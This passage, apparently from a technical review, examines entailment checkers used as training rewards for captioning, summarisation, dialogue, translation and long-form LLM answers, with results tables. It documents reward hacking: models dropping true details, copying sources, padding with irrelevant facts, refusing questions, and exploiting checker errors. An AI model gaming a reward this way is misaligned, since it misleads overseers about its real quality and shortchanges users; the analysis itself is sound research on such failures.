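Each video has about 20 or 40 human captions. Ent is the highest probability, across those captions, that a human caption entails the generated one. Pasunuru and Bansal set λ to 0.45 for MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 videos, and to 0.75 for the smaller YouTube2Text. They chose these values to be close to the supervised model's average CIDEr.

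CIDEnt penalises neutral captions as well as contradictory ones, so it covers invented details, whereas factENTNLI withdraws credit only for contradictions. But CIDEnt does not penalise a caption with a probability of 0.40 for entailment and 0.55 for neutral, even though neutral is more likely. The penalty is also fixed, so the whale caption still scores 1.48 or 1.18, depending on which λ applies. Both scores are well above the supervised average, so training could still make the caption more likely.

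| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr (× 100) | CIDEnt (× 100) | Captions failing the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT, supervised only | 38.6 | 44.6 | 34.4 | 23% |
| MSR-VTT, with CIDEr | 39.1 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 30% |
| MSR-VTT, with CIDEnt | 40.5 | 51.7 | 44.0 | 17% |
| YouTube2Text, supervised only | 52.4 | 83.9 | 68.1 | 21% |
| YouTube2Text, with CIDEr | 53.3 | 89.4 | 69.4 | 27% |
| YouTube2Text, with CIDEnt | 54.4 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 23% |

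The last column gives the share of captions that failed, calculated by dividing the gap between CIDEr and CIDEnt by the penalty for each failure. This assumes that the published scores use the same λ as training, which makes the penalty 45 or 75 points. Training on CIDEr raised the share of failures in both collections. Adding the entailment term brought it below the supervised level in one collection and most of the way back to that level in the other. The only visible drawback was a slight drop in CIDEr and one other overlap score on YouTube2Text.

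The same entailment model supplied both the reward and this measurement, so the human comparison matters more. For 250 MSR-VTT videos, people judged the CIDEnt caption more relevant in 18.4% of cases and the CIDEr caption in 11.6%, and saw no difference in 70%. On YouTube2Text, they preferred the CIDEnt caption in 13.6% of cases and the CIDEr caption in 8.4%. Both margins are small, but Pasunuru and Bansal found them statistically significant. On MSR-VTT, the two models' captions were equally coherent.

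Adding an entailment penalty did not make up for a poor main reward. When Pasunuru and Bansal trained on BLEU, the BLEU score rose, but people rated the captions below those of the supervised model. People still rated them lower when the reward included both BLEU and the penalty.

More recent rewards for video captioning check smaller pieces of text. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large vision-language model splits each caption into claims and checks them against the video. A true detail can therefore pass even if no human caption mentions it. *MVRCap* (2026) combines a factuality check with a length limit and a coverage reward based on a language model's answers to questions about the video, given only the caption.

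### Summaries, and a checker that could not rank them

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, made entailment a separate reward for news summaries. An entailment model takes the reference summary as the premise and tests each generated sentence against it:

entailment reward = average entailment probability × (length of summary ÷ length of reference)

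The length factor is included because very short sentences get misleadingly high probabilities. A summary a third as long as the reference, with an average probability of 0.9, scores only 0.30. But the factor has no upper limit, so a summary with an average probability of 0.5 scores 0.50 if it is as long as the reference and 0.75 if it is 1.5 times as long.

They combined this with either ordinary ROUGE-L or a version that gives important words more weight. A separate model, trained on the passages people had marked as answers in a reading test, estimated which words were important. To avoid choosing weights for the rewards, they switched between the two with each batch of articles.

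| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Importance-weighted ROUGE-L | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.37 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| Importance-weighted ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Adding entailment to ordinary ROUGE-L improved all three scores, but adding it to the weighted version made little difference. The largest gains were in METEOR, an overlap score that gives recall more weight than precision. Longer summaries tend to have higher recall, so the length factor may explain some of the METEOR gains.

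The average entailment probability rose only slightly, from 27.2% after supervised training to 28.2% with ROUGE-L as the reward and 29.0% with entailment, so ROUGE-L alone accounted for more than half of the gain. The entailment reward did not increase copying. About 10.3% of the four-word sequences in these summaries were new, compared with 10.2% under ROUGE-L and 8.8% after supervised training.

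Human judges compared the model trained with importance and entailment rewards to only one other system, the pointer-generator, an older summariser trained by imitation. In 100 comparisons, they found the new model's summary more relevant in 55 cases and the older model's in 34. We can't tell from this how much the entailment reward contributed, because the two systems also differed in the importance reward and the use of reinforcement learning.

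Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues point out in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019) that this work did not test correctness. They had crowdworkers check 100 summaries from each of three systems against the articles. The pointer-generator had errors in 8% of its summaries, while two newer systems with higher ROUGE scores had errors in 25% and 26%.

They then tested the entailment models without training a generator on them. A summariser proposed several summaries of an article, and the program chose the one with the highest score:

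score = average over summary sentences of the highest entailment probability from any article sentence

For 107 articles, the five candidates that people had checked included both a correct and an incorrect summary.

| How the program chose | Chosen summaries with errors |
|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | 42.1% |
| At random | 50.7% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% |
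| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

Decomposable attention, the design that Pasunuru and Bansal used in both of their rewards, did no better than chance. Their summary reward used more varied training data and a different premise, so it may have worked better. On 100 new articles, using ESIM to choose summaries raised the share with errors from 26% to 29%. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. BERT was not available for that test.

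One article described a house built for a former Australian prime minister, which opened for inspection a day after his death. In a generated sentence, the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence a probability of at least 96%, probably because nearly all of its words occur in the article. When Falke and colleagues tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences about the same content, the best model picked the incorrect sentence 32% of the time, while people picked it 16% of the time.

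Barrantes (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, repeated the ranking task with newer models trained on harder sentence pairs and found significantly higher accuracy. *PrefixNLI* (2025) used MiniCheck, a checker with 7 billion parameters that compares each summary sentence with the whole article, and cited earlier findings that MiniCheck's verdicts correlate strongly with human judgements. A generator can still find an easy way to satisfy a better checker. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a strong checker as the whole reward and found that a generator learned to copy its sources.

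### Replies that agree with a persona

A persona is a short list of facts that a chatbot should treat as true of itself, such as "I'm 40 years old". A supervised chatbot given this fact introduced itself as 50. To prevent such errors, Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, compared each reply with every fact in the persona:

persona reward = average P(entailment) − 2 × average P(contradiction)

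This made up 40% of the total reward. Relevance to the previous message had a weight of 16%, and fluency and lack of repetition had 22% each. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best word overlap with human replies.

A neutral reply gets a persona reward of zero. If a reply mentions the chatbot's age and has probability p of getting it right, its expected reward is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds two thirds. F1, by comparison, can reward reporting a finding that is probably absent. But the persona reward still favors stating facts, so it could make the chatbot talk about itself more. With this reward alone, the chatbot repeated its persona whatever the other person said.

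With the full reward, people saw an improvement. Seven judges assessed replies in 100 conversations:

| Judges' verdict | Supervised only | With the full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the persona | 43.7% | 52.7% |
| Neutral | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Contradicting | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The gain came more from a drop in neutral replies than from a drop in contradictions, and the 3.7-point drop in contradictions is small for a sample of 100 conversations. Plausibility did not fall, and word overlap with human replies rose slightly. The only measure that worsened was perplexity, which rose slightly, so the model predicted human replies a little less well.

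The entailment model probably missed many contradictions. It was 93.6% accurate on its own test, but it labelled only 1.8% of the pairs of reply and fact as contradictions, both before and after training. A persona has at most five facts, so the model flagged at most about 9% of the supervised replies. The judges found contradictions in 17.7% of them, although they also counted contradictions of the earlier conversation, which was not part of the model's input.

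*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses that omission. It replaces the entailment model with a language model as judge, and one of the judge's scores compares a reply with the speaker's earlier lines. Training on these scores led to less inconsistency than supervised training or prompting.

### Translation rewarded for meaning

BLEU gives no credit for a synonym and can prefer a translation with the opposite meaning. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", "None of this takes a toll" scored 26.0 and "All of this is certain to take its toll" scored 18.9. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, replaced BLEU with a reward called SimiLe:

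SimiLe = LP^0.25 × similarity

LP = e^(1 − longer length ÷ shorter length)

The program computes the similarity by averaging the vectors for each sentence's word fragments and comparing the two averages. The vectors come from training on nearly 17 million pairs of paraphrases. On this measure, the correct sentence above scored 77.2 and the negated one 54.5.

The length penalty, LP, was added because the translator wrote long sentences that repeated words when it was rewarded for similarity alone. Penalising only long translations made them too short, so the final version penalises both long and short ones. The penalty is mild, since a translation 50% longer than the reference loses only 12% of its score.

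Wieting and colleagues used minimum risk training, which is closely related to reinforcement learning. The translation model generated eight translations of a sentence, and each update made those that scored above average more likely. The researchers also kept part of the supervised loss. Professional translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well the translation conveyed the reference's meaning.

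| Source language | BLEU: supervised | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on SimiLe | Rating: supervised | Rating: trained on BLEU | Rating: trained on SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

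Training on SimiLe raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did. Wieting and colleagues attribute this to SimiLe's partial credit, which gives different rewards to translations with similar BLEU scores. Training on the average of BLEU and SimiLe gave BLEU scores between those from training on either metric alone in every language.

The gains in human ratings are less certain. For German and Russian, SimiLe was significantly better than BLEU as a reward, but it significantly beat supervised training only for Russian. All the ratings are low, since a score of 1 means the translation has the right topic but the wrong meaning.

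For Turkish, people rated the SimiLe translations significantly worse than both alternatives, even though they had the highest BLEU and similarity scores. The main problem was repetition, and Wieting and colleagues suspect that the method needs a reasonably good translator to start from. The reward may also contribute, because averaging vectors ignores word order and the length penalty is too weak to rule out much repetition.

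The similarity measure also depends most on words with specific meanings. Compared with training on BLEU, training on SimiLe improved accuracy by 1.5 points on numbers and 0.6 on nouns, but barely improved it on words such as "the". In one failure, the SimiLe system translated a sentence as "There are no Dr. Caglar." when the reference was "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:". It was the only system to include the name, but people gave its translation a score of 0.

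A similarity reward can also do too little to control wording. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to summarise conversations. With BERTScore as the only reward, the model scored 47.2 on ROUGE-1. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised ROUGE-1 to 58.0, while BERTScore rose only from 83.1 to 83.2. Very different wordings can therefore get nearly the same BERTScore, although these scores don't show which summaries readers would prefer.

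### Entailment terms in GRPO training

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, provide the clearest test of an added entailment term in a current language model. The model reads the record of a patient in intensive care, lists five likely heart diagnoses and explains its reasoning. An entailment model compares this reasoning with each part of the record:

grounding = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

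The part with the strongest verdict, for or against, sets the grounding score. This score is rescaled to between 0 and 1 and given a weight of 2 in the reward, while correct diagnoses and correct formatting each have a weight of 1.

| Model | Grounding without the term (× 100) | Grounding with the term (× 100) | Diagnosis F1 without the term | Diagnosis F1 with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 77.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
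| Gemma-3-4B | 39.4 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 49.3 |

Adding the term raised grounding by 12 to 21 points and lowered diagnostic F1 by 3 to 5. Models trained with the term and models trained without it both had a higher F1 than the untrained models.

The gains shrank when a different entailment model did the scoring. According to the checker used in training, the share of diagnoses that were both wrong and contradicted by the record fell by 1.5 to 13.4 points across five models, compared with their untrained versions. According to the second checker, it fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the second checker is less sensitive because it had no medical training. But the same pattern would appear if the models had partly learned to write what the first checker accepts. Automatic models made all these judgements, so it is unclear how much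 of the gain a doctor would recognise.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used an entailment model to check citations. A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5, then gains another 0.5 if the cited documents support it or loses 0.5 if they don't. A citation on a statement without a correct answer earns nothing, so the model can't increase this reward by adding well-supported but irrelevant statements. A later stage of training rewards refusing to answer when the documents are insufficient.

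One 8-billion-parameter model's citation score rose from 74.7 to 88.0 on the ASQA dataset. On the same questions, a smaller model that answered without first reasoning had its score for correct answers fall from 62.5 to 51.3. Another model went from answering between 1% and 4% of questions to answering all of them, including those whose answers were not in the documents, which resembles over-reporting. The answer, citation and refusal rewards changed together, so these effects can't be attributed to the entailment check alone.

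The check can also be a minor part of a reward with many terms. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) gives factual consistency a weight of 5, the same as a correct citation. The largest weight, 10, goes to a penalty for citing a passage number that doesn't exist. A program can detect that error without understanding the text, and a statement that avoids it can still be false.

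| Study | Added or substituted term | Did it reduce the specific fault? | Cost | Did people confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasunuru and Bansal, video captions | Entailment penalty on CIDEr | Yes: captions failing the check fell from 30% to 17% and from 27% to 23% | Almost none | Yes, by small margins |
| Pasunuru and Bansal, summaries | Entailment alternating with ROUGE | Barely: with entailment alone, its score was 29.0%, against 28.2% with ROUGE | None visible | Not separately |
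| Falke and colleagues, summaries | Entailment used to choose a summary, without training | No with ESIM on new articles; yes with BERT on the first set | Some correct summaries replaced | People counted the errors |
| Mesgar and colleagues, dialogue | Persona entailment beside relevance and fluency | Yes: contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0% | Slightly higher perplexity | Yes, in 100 conversations |
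| Wieting and colleagues, translation | Similarity of meaning in place of BLEU | Partly: better credit for meaning, but more repetition in Turkish | Worse Turkish translations | Better than BLEU for German and Russian, worse for Turkish |
| Tamo and colleagues, diagnosis | Entailment beside correctness | Yes, but by less with a second checker | 3 to 5 points of F1 | No human judgements |
| Sim and colleagues, cited answers | Entailment check on citations | Citations improved, with several rewards changed at once | Fewer correct answers in one model | No human judgements |

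## What happens when entailment is itself the main reward?

When entailment is the main reward, the generated text becomes more accurate but usually contains less. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained news summarisers to write summaries that follow from the article in the main study of such a reward, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. With their largest model, the share of summaries that people found fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, and the summaries became nearly a fifth shorter. A much smaller model's summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries. Later rewards of this kind, used to train models to write long answers, also tended to shorten the text, and they led to true statements that don't answer the question and sentences copied from the source.

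### The article as the premise

Most of the entailment rewards described so far compare the generated text with a reference. Roit and colleagues use the article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, so this stage of training needs no reference summaries. The reward for a finished summary is

reward = (1 − α) · log P(article entails summary) + α · log(π₀(summary) / π(summary))

where π is the policy and π₀ is the supervised summariser it started from. The second term is the KL penalty, and α sets its weight.

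The summariser and the NLI model each have 11 billion parameters. The articles come from XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news stories in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the article. Opening sentences often contain details missing from the rest of the story, and earlier work found that only about 20% of these sentences follow from the remaining text. A summariser trained to imitate them therefore learns to add details that aren't in the article.

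| Training | NLI score (%) | Supported, according to people (%) | Salient (%) | Concise (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, on entailed references only | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

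The NLI score is the share of summaries that the checker accepts. The human figures come from 100 summaries per system, each rated by three people. A summary is salient if it contains the important information.

At α = 0.1, the NLI score rose by 31 points and the human score for support by 29. If the summariser had mainly learned to exploit the checker's mistakes, the human score would have risen much less, so most of the gain was real. At α = 0.2, the gains were 19 and 12 points. The two versions also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, so α may not explain the whole difference.

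The NLI score at α = 0.1 was still 38 points above the human score. The gap was already 37 points in the supervised model, so training did not create it. Part of it comes from the instructions to the raters, who had to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article. The checker also missed small additions. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained an invented or unsupported detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job.

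Training only on references that the same checker judged entailed raised the human score by just 4 points. The entailment reward led to little copying, with the average stretch of copied text staying at about one word. Overlap with the references (ROUGE-1) fell from 45.3 to 41.8 at α = 0.1, but people judged only 23.6% of the references fully supported, so a summary can lose overlap by leaving out an unsupported detail.

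### Why leaving out a detail pays

If the checker's probability for a summary is roughly the product of its probabilities for the separate details, adding a detail can never raise the entailment part of the reward, because it multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. Even a detail with a 99% chance of being supported lowers that part slightly, whereas reporting a finding with a 30% chance of being present can raise expected F1. Only the KL penalty counteracts the pressure to drop details.

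The best policy under a KL penalty has a standard form, which for this reward is

π(summary) ∝ π₀(summary) × P(entailment)^((1 − α) / α)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The exponent is 4 when α is 0.2 and 9 when α is 0.1. The table applies this to a detail that the starting model includes in half of its summaries.

| Probability that the article supports the detail | How often the best policy includes it, α = 0.2 | How often the best policy includes it, α = 0.1 |
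|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 48% |
| 90% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

The reward nearly eliminates the doubtful detail, as intended, which improves the summary when that detail is false. But it also makes the 90% detail much rarer, even though that detail is usually correct. Dropping a true and useful detail to earn more reward is reward hacking.

Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 articles through training at α = 0.2 and inspected 60 cases in which the checker's verdict had changed, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the new summary had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. For example, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In 13 cases, a vaguer phrase replaced a specific one, as when astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of having "landed in Florida". The new summary changed the main claim in 16 cases and replaced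 a person or thing in that claim in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

These summarisers erred in the opposite direction from the X-ray generators described earlier, gaining reward by including fewer details rather than by naming more findings.

More and more of the 220-million-parameter model's summaries passed the entailment check, but they shrank to half the length of the references. Summaries from models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, trained with the same settings, changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at satisfying the reward and the KL penalty together. A larger starting model may also assign lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL penalty a better safeguard.

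How much the summaries shorten may also depend on how many errors there are to remove. On summaries of Reddit posts, the checker already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's output. Training with α = 0.1 raised this to 99.4% and shortened the summaries by only 4%, from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. On the same task, summaries from an earlier model trained on human preferences averaged 37.1 tokens, with an NLI score of 94.6%.

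### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, so it leaves more room for omission than a one-sentence summary. Rewards for long answers are usually based on precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. To measure it, a system splits the answer into claims, retrieves documents on each and runs an entailment check with those documents as the premise.

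If S of an answer's T claims have support, a further claim with probability p of being supported raises precision on average when

(S + p) / (T + 1) > S / T, which simplifies to p > S / T

A claim therefore raises the reward only if it is more reliable than the average of those already in the answer. Dropping the weaker claims raises that average, so the next-weakest claim then falls below it. If this continues, only the most certain claim remains. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, classifies shortening an answer to avoid penalties as reward hacking and calls it "penalty-induced conservatism".

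Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) when they tried to train a model for factual accuracy alone. When they rewarded detail as well, the model could earn reward by giving correct facts that had little to do with the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

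Their reward has three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, and the third is meant to catch irrelevant answers. VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and checks them against web search results, supplies S and T. The original took about two minutes per answer, so the team built a version that takes less than five seconds.

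They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
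| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With precision as the only reward, the average answer made fewer claims (40.1, down from 45.6), but more of them had support (30.0, up from 23.5). The added 1 in the denominator probably helped keep answers from shrinking to a few safe claims, because an answer with a single correct claim scores 0.50 and one with 50 correct claims scores 0.98.

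Adding the detail term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. These answers scored higher on both factual measures than those from the model trained on precision alone, but they were padded with general facts that had little to do with the question. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore chose the version without the detail term as their main model. They had no human ratings, so the evidence that the answers stayed useful comes from a model's judgement.

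In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods, including this one, and found much smaller gains from it than originally reported. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so their result doesn't show what the full method can do.

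They found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because the relevance term had too little influence to offset them. About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained such claims. The share was similar or higher for the other methods that produced long answers, so this training may not have caused the padding, but the reward did not discourage it.

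### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the count of claims with a single binary reward. A language model compares the answer with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

This removes the incentive to pad an answer, because ten extra true statements don't raise the reward. A claim that the retrieved pages don't mention doesn't lower it either, whereas VeriScore counts such a claim as unsupported. But every added claim could contradict the pages, so a short answer is still the safest. As with the summaries, the KL penalty is the main protection against omission.

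The tests used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a model judges the quality of answers.

| Reward | False or unsupported claims in long answers (%) | Wrong answers to short questions (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Single verdict | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 with the single verdict, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). Nearly all of the removed claims were therefore unsupported, so shortening the text was an improvement here. The model trained on VeriScore, by contrast, tended to write broad statements that were trivially true.

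On short questions, the model omits information by refusing to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about little-known facts. It mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess every time, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

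This balance depends on the strength of the KL penalty. In a separate comparison, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers that avoided errors, while a weight of 0.003 kept the answers informative. Training also stopped early if any general ability dropped by more than 10%, which probably helped preserve the AlpacaEval score.

Gains from both rewards vary with the starting model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested them with a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, capped at an expected number. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with the single verdict. For Qwen3-8B, it barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 and 65.8 respectively. A measure that counts only errors would not show this, because it does not count the correct claims that disappear.

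### Copied sentences and empty ones

When the model receives source passages along with the question, copying is another safe choice. Pham and colleagues rewarded answers for the share of sentences that the passages support. Before they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on this reward, the checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones. The table shows the results of the training and of two common remedies they tried afterward.

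| Training | Reward (%) | Words copied (%) | Length (words) | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Contains the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

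With the support reward alone, the answers shrank to 14 words, most of them copied. Each remedy discouraged one way of gaming this reward but not the others. The KL penalty held copying at its starting level, but the model refused more often and wrote more empty sentences, which are sentences that the question alone already supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. With the penalty for copying, the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions.

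Pham and colleagues' solution is to credit a sentence only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and the model did not copy most of it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, whereas in ordinary GRPO a copied sentence receives the advantage of its whole answer.

Across five question sets, this training raised the number of supported sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer, and the answers grew from 97 to 109 words. In a test with another model, human annotators found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. One drawback is that the trained models decline to answer less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer, because a refusal earns no credit.

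### Rewarding what an answer should contain

An entailment reward can work without a reference because it only measures whether the text is supported. Detecting omissions requires some idea of what the text should have included, which two newer methods provide with a list of facts or points for each question.

The first is KLCF, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The important claims that pass become a checklist of facts the model can already state correctly. An answer then earns three factual rewards:

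recall = checklist facts stated correctly ÷ all checklist facts

precision = checklist facts stated correctly ÷ checklist facts stated correctly or contradicted

truthfulness = average estimated probability that each claim in the answer is true

A small model trained on the Wikipedia verdicts estimates these probabilities, so training itself needs no searches. The full reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

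Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three factual rewards for Qwen2.5-14B. The first two result columns come from LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rate is against the untrained model on another set of questions.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate (%) |
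|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8 |

With truthfulness as the only factual reward, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell by almost half. Adding a reward for precision on the checklist recovered little of the loss, because an answer that omits a fact doesn't contradict it. Recall stayed at its starting level only in the versions that rewarded it. Without the truthfulness reward, those versions kept little or none of the gain in precision, so both the recall and truthfulness rewards were necessary.

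The very high win rates are partly due to a weak baseline, a model not trained to follow instructions. In a better test, which started from the instruction-trained version of the same model, KLCF raised recall on LongWiki from 0.548 to 0.708 and precision from 0.548 to 0.580. However, the checklist is limited to facts that the starting model already produced, so omitting any other fact is not penalized.

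The second method uses a list of points that a good answer should cover, written by stronger language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared rewards for support and coverage, separately and together, on Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers with every claim supported (%) | Coverage of the list (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 |
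| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage and the number of claims by more than a quarter each. With a second model, which had 8 billion parameters, both fell by more than half. In early runs, this model's answers also shortened so quickly that the team added a penalty for very short ones.

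Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims, and fewer than one answer in ten was free of unsupported claims. The combined reward gave support a weight of 0.5, coverage 0.4 and relevance 0.1. For Qwen3-4B, it improved both support and coverage over the untrained model, but the gain in support was less than a third of that from rewarding support alone.

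## How far can the entailment check be trusted, as a reward and as a measure?

An entailment checker is less accurate on text from a generator trained to pass it than on ordinary text. Recent checkers make fewer mistakes than those of 2019, but still enough for a generator to exploit. Checkers also differ in how they treat a finding that an X-ray description leaves out, which can change how much improvement they measure. If the check used in training shows a gain, other measures and people therefore need to confirm it.

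### Why accuracy drops once training begins

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20% of false statements, and a generator makes 16 false attempts at describing an X-ray. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that at least one attempt passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.97

Even a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of false statements would pass at least one in a group of 16 false attempts 56% of the time. If one attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other 15 get 0, GRPO gives the one that passed an advantage of +3.87, so training makes that false statement much more likely.

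An error rate of 20% is realistic for an entailment check. *HalluGuard* (2025) compares checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements that people have checked against documents. MiniCheck, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models have a balanced accuracy of 76% to 78%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements a checker accepts and the share of unsupported statements it rejects.

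That average doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A checker that accepts 94% of supported statements and rejects 60% of unsupported ones scores 77%, and so does one with the two rates reversed. Used as a reward, the first accepts 40% of unsupported statements and the second only 6%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most language models lean towards answering either yes or no, which overall accuracy can hide.

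A checker's errors are rarely independent, because it tends to make the same mistake on similar sentences. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the false statements in ordinary text, and the 20% it misses are all of one kind that it never catches. If training removes the statements it catches from the generator's output and leaves the kind it misses, the checker will catch none of the false statements that remain, even though it would still catch 80% in a new test on ordinary text.

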